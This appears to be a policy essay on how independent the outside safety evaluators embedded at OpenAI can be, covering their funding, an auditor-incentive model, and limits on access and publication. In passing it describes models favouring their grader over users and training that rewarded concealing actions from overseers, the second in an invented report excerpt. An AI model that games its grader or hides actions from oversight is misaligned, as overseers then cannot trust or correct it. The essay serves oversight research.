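According to Transluce's policy, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. None came from the companies themselves. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems.

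More than a third of Transluce's income came from people who worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies it might examine. People at Anthropic gave over five times as much as people at OpenAI, so this would worry me more if Transluce were assessing Anthropic.

 

AI company employees who give their own savings to an organisation that scrutinises AI companies probably want the scrutiny to be tough. But much of their wealth may be in their employer's shares. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose with its results any funding from staff of the developer or of the developer's immediate competitors, so its report on OpenAI should mention both groups of donors.

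Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, and METR's ban likewise applies to current employees, so neither rule covers former employees who still hold shares, or outside investors. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded with Wendy Schmidt. These ties are to OpenAI's rivals, so they are more relevant to METR's work at Anthropic than to its work at OpenAI.

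In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks most of the field has such ties. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving".

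This is hard to rebut as a point about appearance. Bak-Coleman borrows the test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Many reasonable people would trust an oil inspector less if they learned that oil investors had funded the inspectorate.

The comparison is less useful for judging how the findings might be wrong. An oil investor protecting a shareholding would be unlikely to fund people who warn that oil might end civilisation, but the AI donors do roughly that with AI. Their beliefs probably push evaluators towards alarm while their shareholdings push towards leniency, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger, so critics can object to the same donor on either ground. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have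 been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism.

METR and Transluce are also connected through Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser at Transluce. If the two organisations reach similar conclusions about OpenAI, their agreement is still useful evidence, but slightly weaker than agreement between unconnected organisations.

### What refusing cash achieves

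An evaluator that takes no fee can leave an assessment more easily. If OpenAI ended Transluce's pilot, Transluce would lose no income and could still pay its staff. An evaluator that relied on OpenAI's fee to pay its staff would have to find the money elsewhere or let them go. OpenAI also can't delay payment to an unpaid evaluator until it likes the wording of a report.

Outsiders can also easily understand a refusal of cash without seeing any figures, whereas judging Apollo's position would take figures that nobody has published. METR adds that independent funding has let it pursue the research it considers most promising, which makes sense because clients mostly pay for answers to their own questions.

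The benefits of working unpaid depend on the evaluator also refusing everything that works like cash. Apollo Research asks clients for fair market value and says it does not accept "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations it evaluates, outside its evaluation contracts. METR refuses the fee but accepts free tokens that it can use for its own research and engineering, which come close to being a miscellaneous grant, though Apollo's wording leaves open whether it would count free credits as one. On this point, Apollo has the stricter rule, even though it is paid. A fee for defined work is also easier to compare with market rates than an open-ended supply of tokens.

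The unpaid model is hard to scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture is worth more than ten times that amount per year. METR's founder has said that fundraising limits recruitment because METR competes for researchers with AI companies, where pay has been "skyrocketing". Gyges considers METR too small to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and METR now has people working at OpenAI as well. A team that can't afford enough staff may be fully independent but have time to examine only a small part of the company.

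Unpaid work also favours evaluators with generous donors. METR and Transluce can afford it because wealthy people and foundations already support them. A university group or new organisation without such backers couldn't afford to work unpaid, even if it would do the job better. If AI companies and the public came to expect free evaluations, donors would in effect decide who does them, and these donors come from a fairly small circle with similar views about AI.

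Another objection is that a company as rich as OpenAI ought to pay for its own safety checks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for consulting "to avoid subsidizing private actors", with discounts for nonprofits and public bodies. When Transluce's donors fund checks of OpenAI's tests, OpenAI saves that money, and Transluce can't spend it on investigations that no company would commission. The donors include Anthropic's employees, who may be helping to pay for an inspection of their main competitor. A charity might reasonably accept this cost because the public gets a report it would not otherwise have. But the cost becomes harder to justify as the work becomes routine, and harder still if most of the findings stay inside the company.

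An evaluator that refuses OpenAI's money still needs OpenAI's permission to examine its unreleased models, and donor funding can't replace that access. Part of Gyges's complaint about METR at Anthropic is that the company can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes.

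## Long-term partnerships and repeat work

In November, AI safety researchers complained that OpenAI's evaluators would see too little of the company. In response, spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that OpenAI expects "to deepen these relationships over time and share what we learn", and hopes this will help establish best practices for the industry. OpenAI also called the pilot a "first phase", which implies that at least one more will follow.

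Raila was answering complaints about access, so "deepen" probably meant more access. A longer relationship can improve the evaluation, but an evaluator that has worked with OpenAI for years and hopes to return next year also has more to lose by displeasing the company. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired this autumn, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

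### Follow-up work already planned

Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment for early 2027, which would rely on "broader and deeper embedded access". Transluce also expects to build a larger program that places its evaluators inside AI developers.

METR's second assessment, which is provisional, would cover OpenAI's monitors and follow a similar stress test that the two organisations recently finished, according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes. In its description of Goodfire's work, OpenAI gives no end date and says that findings will come out "as the collaboration progresses". Apollo calls its four months of work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, so it presumably hopes for a fuller arrangement afterwards.

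A six-week pilot that starts in early December ends in mid-January, so Transluce will probably be writing its report while it settles the details of its next assessment with OpenAI. That timing is awkward, and METR could face the same overlap. OpenAI could remove much of the pressure by signing the second agreement before the evaluator drafts the first report.

Two of the four relationships are more than two years old. METR and Apollo both tested GPT-4o for OpenAI in 2024. In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as independent testers. METR and Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026.

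### The case for long relationships

An evaluation team new to an AI company has to learn which monitors cover which systems, where the training records are and which engineer can explain them. Two weeks of this would take up a third of a six-week pilot. A team that returns a year later can start testing much sooner.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an evaluator can use knowledge from earlier work. OpenAI gave METR (2026) updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier pilot study of risks across several companies. METR could then compare the two sets of answers, while a new evaluator would have needed access to the first set to do the same.

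Some findings also require evidence from many stages of a model's development. Earlier joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses. A tester who sees only the finished model can't observe that trend. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, in July it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with other recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints from before its release. An evaluator that tested the earlier models itself can make such comparisons with more confidence, because it knows how it ran the tests.

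Trust may also lead to deeper access, since a company will more readily share internal records with evaluators who have already kept its secrets. In June METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, though it could also read the model's raw reasoning. By November OpenAI was offering METR checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from a whole reinforcement learning run. But the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's offer to accept embedded evaluators both became public between those dates, and they may explain more of the change than trust does.

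Trust between organisations also depends on particular people. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the breach. When OpenAI fired Korbak, METR lost someone inside the company who knew its work well.

Repetition improves the tests. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to run periodically rather than with each new public model release. If METR tests OpenAI's monitors again, it can check whether the company fixed the weaknesses found in the first test and whether the fixes created new ones.

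### DeAngelo's theory of auditor independence

The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo explained in 1981 how repeat business could compromise an auditor and why it might not. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out the argument step by step in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*.

An auditor's first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor doesn't yet know the company's books. Auditors competing for a new client know that the later years will be cheaper, so they offer to do the first year for less than it costs them. Accountants call this "low-balling". The winner makes its money back in later years, when its fees exceed its costs.

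That later profit is a quasi-rent, the profit an auditor expects from keeping a particular client. The auditor would lose it if the client left, so the client has some power over what the auditor reports. But the auditor also earns quasi-rents from its other clients, and could lose those if they learned it had covered up a problem. DeAngelo saw the other clients as a kind of "collateral bond" that the auditor forfeits if someone catches it cheating. A large firm has more clients to lose, so on this theory it should be more independent than a small one.

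Simunic and Stein called the argument "essentially mechanistic" and pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. A steep learning curve is more plausible in embedded evaluation, because each AI company has its own training methods and monitors, and no common standard describes them. Financial auditors can apply the same accounting rules to every client.

The theory can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem and can either report it plainly or soften it. The evaluator has a financial reason to soften the finding when

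*p* × *Q* > *q* × *R*

where:

- *p* is the increase in the chance of losing the client if the evaluator reports plainly instead of softening;
- *Q* is the quasi-rent, meaning everything the evaluator expects to gain from keeping this client beyond what it could gain by using its staff elsewhere;
- *q* is the chance that outsiders discover the softening;
- *R* is what the evaluator would then lose from everyone else, including other clients and donors.

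The left side is what an evaluator can expect to lose by reporting candidly, and the right side is what they can expect to lose by softening their findings. An honest evaluator may report plainly whichever is larger, so the inequality measures the pressure on evaluators but can't be used to predict what any of them will do.

### A pilot and a five-year relationship

This calculation compares two situations for a hypothetical evaluator, using assumed figures. In the first, the evaluator is doing a one-off pilot and hopes for one small follow-up project, which would bring in $100,000 more than its next-best project. In the second, it expects to work for the company for another five years and earn $400,000 a year more than it would from its next-best work, or $2 million in total, ignoring interest.

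| | One-off pilot | Five-year relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of losing the client, *p* | 50% | 50% |
| Quasi-rent, *Q* | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected cost of candour, *p* × *Q* | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of discovery, *q* | 10% | 10% |
| Loss elsewhere if discovered, *R* | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Expected cost of softening, *q* × *R* | $300,000 | $300,000 |

In the pilot, the evaluator would be foolish to soften its finding, because it would risk $300,000 to protect $50,000. In the long relationship, however, reporting candidly costs the evaluator more than three times as much as softening. Even if the evaluator also lost this client's work when the softening was discovered, the expected cost of softening would rise only to $500,000.

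With these figures, the long relationship becomes safe again if outsiders have more than a one in three chance of discovering the softening. That would be hard to reach when most of the evidence is on the company's own machines.

The result also depends heavily on *p*, which outsiders can't observe. If OpenAI would rehire a critical evaluator as readily as a lenient one, and the evaluator knows it, *p* is zero and the length of the relationship creates no pressure.

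### Evaluators that take no fee

*Q* in the inequality doesn't have to be a fee. METR and Transluce benefit from being at OpenAI without one, because they see models that other researchers can't and their work gets more attention from governments and potential recruits.

One way to price this is to ask how much of its own budget an unpaid evaluator would give up each year to stay. If it would give up $400,000 a year and expects to stay for five years, *Q* is again $2 million, and the second column of the table applies even though the company pays it nothing.

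Having another company to work with does reduce *Q*. METR already has staff inside Anthropic, so if OpenAI shut METR out, it could still study unreleased models from another leading company. It would lose access to OpenAI's unreleased models, but the loss would be smaller than for an evaluator with no alternative.

Evaluators with a strong sense of mission face the same temptation for more sympathetic reasons. Suppose a team believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that its presence at OpenAI makes one slightly less likely. The team might tone down a report on a moderate problem so that it can still be at OpenAI when a severe one appears. Nobody on the team would gain personally, and the decision might feel responsible. But the public would still get a softened report, and the team could use the same reasoning to soften another the next year.

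The mission also gives groups such as METR a reason to disclose what they find. They exist largely to tell the public about dangerous AI, so suppressing a finding would defeat their purpose, which isn't true of an ordinary contractor. The argument for holding back in order to stay on therefore seems most dangerous for middling findings. A team with clear evidence of an imminent disaster would have little reason to preserve the company's goodwill for later.

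### Evidence from financial auditing

DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the chance that the auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. A long relationship could give the auditor experience that helps in finding problems, but also a dependence on the client that discourages reporting them.

In a hypothetical example, a new auditor finds 50% of serious errors and reports 95% of those, so the public learns of 47.5% of serious errors. After ten years, the auditor finds 70% but reports only 80% of them, so the public learns of 56%. The public is better informed even though the auditor has become less independent. A study that finds better audits after long relationships is therefore weak evidence that the auditors stayed independent.

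Researchers can't count unreported errors, so they look for indirect signs. One is the going-concern warning, in which an auditor says a company may not survive the coming year. Companies dislike these warnings, so an auditor too close to a client might withhold one. Another is the size of a company's accruals, which are entries for income or costs recorded before or after cash changes hands. Managers can use accruals to make profits look better, so extreme ones may mean the auditor was lenient.

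*Does Size Matter?* (2000) used both measures to test whether auditors favour the clients that matter most to a local office. Among companies at risk of financial distress, the larger clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning. In a broader sample, larger clients had smaller accruals. The study attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations, which is consistent with DeAngelo's collateral bond.

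Several studies of tenure, the length of time an auditor has served a client, are also reassuring:

- Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures*, examined 117 companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998. Auditors had failed to give a going-concern warning significantly more often in the early years of a relationship than in later ones.
- Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. Financial reports were worse when the auditor had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight. They were no worse at nine years or more.
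- Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), in *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings*, used about 42,000 annual company records from 1988 to 2000. Accruals became less extreme as tenure grew.

All three studies compare relationships that the companies and auditors chose to continue. A well-run company has little reason to change auditors, and an auditor may drop a client whose books look suspicious. Longer relationships would then be associated with better accounts even if tenure itself had no effect on them.

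Mandatory rotation partly avoids this problem, because the law decides when the relationship ends. In the 1970s, Italy began requiring listed companies to change audit firms at least every nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the incoming firm charged about 16% less than the outgoing one in its first year, even though it worked more hours than usual, and charged more than usual in later years. This fits the low-balling that DeAngelo described, and the extra hours suggest that a new auditor needs time to learn about the client. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

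Other evidence favours rotation. Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, ran a laboratory market in which participants playing auditors were less willing to issue reports biased towards management when the rules forced them to rotate. The experiment isolates the effect of incentives, but it leaves out the main benefit of a long relationship because a laboratory auditor has little to learn about its client.

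Familiarity between individuals may matter more than familiarity between firms. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, studied audits of Australian companies in 1995. Audit partners, the senior accountants in charge, were less likely to give going-concern warnings to distressed companies whose audits they had led for more than seven years, although accruals at companies with long-serving partners looked no worse.

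On balance, an auditor's inexperience with a client seems to be a bigger danger than closeness to it during the first few years they work together. OpenAI's pilot is well within that period. Even the "short" relationships in the study by Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds lasted two or three years, compared with four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. The evidence therefore supports bringing the same evaluators back at least once or twice.

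It supports decade-long relationships much more weakly. Investors can sue a financial auditor that misses a fraud, and regulators can fine it or stop it from practising. These threats make the right side of the inequality larger, and they may explain much of the good behaviour of long-serving auditors. No comparable body of law applies to AI evaluators. Bankruptcy also exposes some bad audits within a year or two, and no equivalent event regularly exposes bad AI evaluations.

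### Few companies and few evaluators

A large audit firm has thousands of clients, so losing one hardly matters. Only six companies signed the White House accord in September. An evaluator that earned equal amounts from five of them would lose a fifth of that income if one left, and couldn't easily find a replacement.

The evaluators are also scarce, which works in their favour. OpenAI has relied on METR and Apollo for several generations of models. If it dropped either one, it would have to teach a newcomer about its systems and explain to the public why a well-known critic had left. If these deterrents cut *p* from 50% to 10% in the five-year example, the expected cost of candour would fall from $1 million to $200,000, below the $300,000 expected cost of softening.

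The history of auditing suggests that a shortage of auditors can protect their independence. According to the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, auditors were once willing to quit clients because they had more work than they could manage. From the mid-1970s there were far more auditors than clients needed, and commercial pressure grew. AI evaluators are closer to the position of auditors before the mid-1970s, especially since six companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December.

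The evaluators' bargaining power may not last, though. Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows that a big consulting firm can enter the field quickly. A company could also replace a specialist with a less demanding auditor and still say it had kept a voluntary pledge. Evaluators are hard to replace only if the company, or someone with influence over it, cares about the difference in quality.

With so few companies, an evaluator's behaviour at one affects its prospects at the others. DeAngelo assumed that other clients would punish an auditor for being lenient, because they were paying for its credibility. AI companies might instead avoid an evaluator known for being harsh. If a candid report about OpenAI reduced the chance of keeping work at four other companies by five percentage points each, and each relationship was worth $2 million, the expected cost of candour would rise by $400,000 to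 $600,000, twice the expected cost of softening the report.

An evaluator's independence is safer if people outside AI companies could punish it for being lenient, as METR's donors and the potential buyers of Apollo's Watcher could.

Rotating evaluators is difficult in a small field. If six companies had to change evaluators every few years and only a handful of organisations could do the work, those organisations would mostly swap clients. An evaluator leaving OpenAI would probably go next to one of its rivals, with detailed knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models. Confidentiality agreements would help, but OpenAI might still show the evaluator less from the start. Changing the individuals within each team would avoid that problem and address the familiarity that Carey and Simnett found in audit partners. Replacing two people a year would completely change a team the size of Apollo's every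 three years.

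## OpenAI's control over access and publication

An evaluator that loses OpenAI's fee can look for another client or a donor, but only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models. Access therefore seems to make evaluators more dependent on OpenAI than money does, and METR and Transluce rely on that access as much as Apollo does.

The threat of losing money also influences only evaluators who care about it, whereas limits on access restrict what any evaluator can find. Suppose three of OpenAI's 20 training runs rewarded deceptive behaviour. An evaluator who examines one run at random has a 15% chance of seeing a bad one. The chance of seeing at least one rises to 60% with five random runs and 89% with ten. If OpenAI picks the runs, the odds depend on how it picks, and even well-meaning staff might offer the run with the tidiest records.

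A company can also restrict access in small ways that are harder to recognize than an unpaid invoice, which plainly breaks an agreement. If the company takes two weeks to approve a request for log files, the evaluator often can't tell whether the delay is deliberate or the company is just busy, and the public is unlikely to hear about it.

But OpenAI needs its evaluators too. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has resisted government-led oversight and argued that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside organisations such as Apollo. That argument would be much harder to make if Apollo left in protest. Evaluators can also do useful work from outside the company, as Transluce does when it investigates AI incidents. Access probably does constrain evaluators more than money does, but mostly when OpenAI can restrict it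 without outsiders noticing.

### Who decides what evaluators see

OpenAI and each evaluator negotiate a scope before the work starts. After that, the evaluator can ask for more, and OpenAI decides.

Transluce says its staff will initially use "a handful" of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and will read the models' raw chains of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers). They may also review some of OpenAI's alignment tests, its safety case documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, and can run some of their own tools on the models. Transluce will publish what further access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

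METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That run is a sensible choice if bigger runs produce more dangerous models, though METR won't learn whether a smaller run produced a more dangerous one.

OpenAI's description of Apollo's access is longer but leaves more to interpretation. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI offers "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data for the first stage of the work. OpenAI controls the files, and someone has to judge which of the training data is relevant.

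OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check people who will handle its unreleased models, but it could interpret "conflict of interest" broadly enough to exclude a researcher who has criticised it in public. Transluce's promise to disclose refusals applies to requests for access, so its readers might never learn that OpenAI had rejected a member of its team.

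Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have "very narrow scopes to their access". Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Apollo had warned in September, in its principles for embedded work, that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the access they need.

Lama Ahmad replied on X that the evaluators were getting deep access to highly sensitive research tools and models, and that OpenAI had chosen the ones that matter most for timely safety claims. The pilot goes further than OpenAI's earlier practice. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, outside testers by default got models the company intended to release, and they got deeper access only when an evaluation required it.

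Ahmad was defending the depth of the access, while Von Arx was complaining that it was too narrow, so both could be right. Deep access to one training run can answer many questions about that run. Breadth matters more for a claim like the third one on Apollo's list, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator can refute that claim with one clear case from anywhere in the company, but needs to look almost everywhere to support it.

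### Speaking to OpenAI's staff

Von Arx also said that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with people on a pre-approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive.

Evaluators can't request a document they don't know exists. An engineer might mention over coffee that a team restarted a training run after odd results, and the evaluator could ask for the records of the first attempt. Without that remark, the evaluator would probably examine the second attempt and find nothing wrong. Slack would provide similar leads, since people often discuss a problem there long before anyone writes a report.

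OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can ask the company for formal statements about things they have learned informally. This helps evaluators who already know whom to ask, but a worried employee who isn't on the list still couldn't discuss a concern properly with Apollo without managers knowing, because Apollo would have to tell OpenAI first.

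Recent dismissals may make employees even more cautious. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that an internal investigation found a significant breach of trust and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns.

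In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs didn't allow. They say that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak, the technical contact for METR, tried to follow the rules as they stood. They also say that Balesni, who was working on commitments between AI companies, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Their explanation of Wang's case concerns access to an executive's email and doesn't involve evaluators.

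Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the dismissals may affect employees the same way in either case. The three write that their former colleagues are now afraid to work in ways that were normal before the dismissals. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Still, an employee who isn't sure why a colleague was fired will probably say less to an embedded evaluator.

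The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's list of approved contacts partly meets this request, since anyone on it knows the company expects them to talk, but it may make other employees more reluctant to do so.

In the letter, five weeks before the pilot began, Korbak and colleagues also worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI kept working with METR. It is not known whether OpenAI limited the access because of the dismissals or for other reasons.

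### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December several outlets reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assignment. The reports are based on one sentence by Apollo's Alex Meinke. On 4 December EconoTimes quoted the phrase "one part of one model's training" without saying where Meinke had used it. A day later Faisal quoted the whole sentence and traced it to a social media post. Neither account gives the post's date or anything else Meinke wrote in it.

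Meinke wrote that OpenAI "has interpreted the full scope" of the assessment in this way, which describes a disagreement over what the two sides had agreed. The headlines' word, "narrowed", suggests instead that OpenAI changed the terms afterwards. The practical result for Apollo's team may be the same, but OpenAI would be more clearly at fault if it had gone back on settled terms.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the remark a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that the company was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks were ongoing.

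Meinke was writing about the full scope and Chen about the initial access, so their statements don't flatly contradict each other. OpenAI might have offered one part of one model's training as a start and left the rest undecided. But a reader of its November announcement would have expected more than Meinke described, because the announcement referred to models in the plural and listed several kinds of access for the first stage alone, including flagged behaviours and records of interventions in training.

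Under the narrow scope, Apollo could test at best a fraction of what it set out to test. Its first claim, that training did not reward subversion, would apply to only one part of one model's training. The claim about internal use would be almost impossible to test, because training records don't show what a model did once OpenAI's staff began working with it. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale similarly judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Apollo also has only four months, and unless OpenAI extends the pilot, each week spent negotiating leaves one less for testing.

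Chen's reply also shows how access can constrain an evaluator. OpenAI treated a public complaint as a bargaining move while it was still deciding what to let Apollo see, and an evaluator with a weaker reputation might stay quiet in a similar dispute.

### What the evaluators may publish

Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI approved testers' publications for both confidentiality and factual accuracy, and the accuracy check could lead to arguments over wording. The pilot's terms look better for the evaluators because Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

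Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule may be hard to enforce, because almost any evidence from inside OpenAI is confidential and the company can truthfully give that as its reason. The rule does protect Apollo's conclusions, which Apollo can usually state without revealing how OpenAI trains its models.

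**Attestation.** Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that OpenAI left one training environment out of its safety review. Apollo can report the omission if it finds a record of it. If it finds none, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo must leave out the engineer's information, but it may tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

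Some rule like this makes sense because people misremember things, and an engineer talking casually may be thinking of another model. An attestation also commits the company, which would look far worse for formally confirming something false than for one engineer's mistake. But the rule lets OpenAI decide which parts of its employees' testimony reach the public, and the company has less reason to confirm the embarrassing parts.

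The restriction on internal-only models affects Transluce most. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released, but the agreement prevents them from publishing any results about it, even though concern about models that companies use internally is one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators.

How long a tester must keep results confidential can depend on how the agreement defines a non-public model. In the 2025 excerpts, a model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the tester's proposed publication date, so a tester could wait for the release and then publish. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of a model, so results from an unreleased training checkpoint would stay confidential even after OpenAI released the finished model. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets. It is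 unclear whether the pilot's agreements use similar wording.

OpenAI may also delay publication. According to Constantin, the principles OpenAI published in September include time for the developer to fix problems before evaluators report them. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. A delay protects users while the flaw remains unfixed, but it can also make a report outdated, because OpenAI may have replaced the model within 90 days.

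Meta-transparency, the right to explain such limits in public, applies to all of them. Apollo describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a slightly weaker version, since it may say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions. A removal that left the conclusion intact but made it impossible to check might not meet that condition.

Meta-transparency can't restore the missing evidence, but it may discourage unreasonable requests to remove material. The company might have an awkward figure removed if nobody would know, but leave it in if the report would disclose the request.

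### A worked example of a redacted report

Suppose an evaluator examines the training environments in which a model practised its tasks, to find out whether any of them rewarded deception. Its published report contains this paragraph, which is invented:

> We examined [redacted] training environments. In [redacted] of them, the model earned a higher score when it concealed an action from its overseers. We conclude that training rewarded subversion. OpenAI asked us to remove the figures. Removing them does not change our conclusion, but readers cannot check it without them.

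Readers can infer that the evaluator found at least one such environment, since the conclusion would otherwise make no sense. They also know that OpenAI saw the finding before publication and that the evaluator still published it. The conclusion is fairly credible even without the evidence, because an evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI would have had no reason to invent it.

The reader can't tell how serious the problem is. The company claimed that training did not reward subversion at all, so a single bad environment refutes the claim. The paragraph would read the same whether the evaluator had found 2 bad environments out of 2,000 or 400. Two might be a slip that had no effect on the finished model, while 400 would suggest that something was badly wrong with how the company designs its training. The reader also doesn't know how large the extra reward was, or whether the company has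 since removed those environments.

The missing number matters much more when the conclusion is favourable. Suppose the evaluator writes that it examined [redacted] environments and found none that rewarded concealment. If 20 of the 2,000 environments did reward concealment and the evaluator checked 30 at random, it would have about a 74% chance of missing all 20. If it checked 300, that chance would fall to about 4%. Without the number, readers can't tell whether the finding is strong evidence or almost none.

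An evaluator could often avoid this problem by publishing a proportion, such as "we checked 15% of the environments, chosen at random." This wouldn't reveal that the company uses, say, 2,000 environments, which it might reasonably hide because rivals could learn something about the scale of its training. Readers couldn't calculate the exact odds that the sample included a bad environment, but they would know that it very probably included at least one if there were 20, and probably missed it if there was only one.

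Redactions harm reassuring reports more than critical ones. Readers can still take a critical conclusion seriously as a warning without seeing its evidence, but to accept a reassuring one they must rely almost entirely on their trust in the evaluator, including in its independence.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Transluce will give its complete findings, including the evidence OpenAI removes from the public report, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

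The Committee also hears disputes. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then escalate to executives and the Committee, and if that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the Committee directly. The direct route is valuable because an executive who wants a finding removed can't prevent the Committee from hearing about it. But the published terms set no deadline for an answer, so a favourable ruling could come after the six-week pilot has ended, when it would be of little use. The terms also don't specify whether the Committee can overrule the company's managers.

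In 2024 OpenAI gave the Committee the authority to delay a model's release over safety concerns, so the Committee can act on a finding that the public never sees. This is a safeguard, but it does little for public trust, because outsiders can't tell whether the Committee read a report carefully or what it did afterwards.

Critics also question how independent the Committee can be. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) points out that almost the same people govern the Foundation and the for-profit company. Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members, all except Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, also sit on the company's board. These nine owe a duty to the nonprofit's mission while overseeing a company whose investors expect returns. The overlap doesn't prove that any of them would suppress a finding, and Kolter, who has chaired the Committee since 2024, is not one of them. But the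 Committee is better described as oversight within OpenAI's structure than as an outside body that hears appeals.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR also went through a similar process at Anthropic this autumn. Six METR employees got access to Anthropic's internal AI tools, along with the equipment and workspace described earlier. METR also used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR generally refuses cash from AI companies and presumably did so here, though Anthropic is one of the companies that give it free tokens.

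METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

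The public therefore got a clear conclusion but a much weaker case for it. METR described the redactions, so readers could at least tell that the strongest evidence was missing. The report still had a large effect. NPR wrote that it had raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, and had led some people to call for new regulation.

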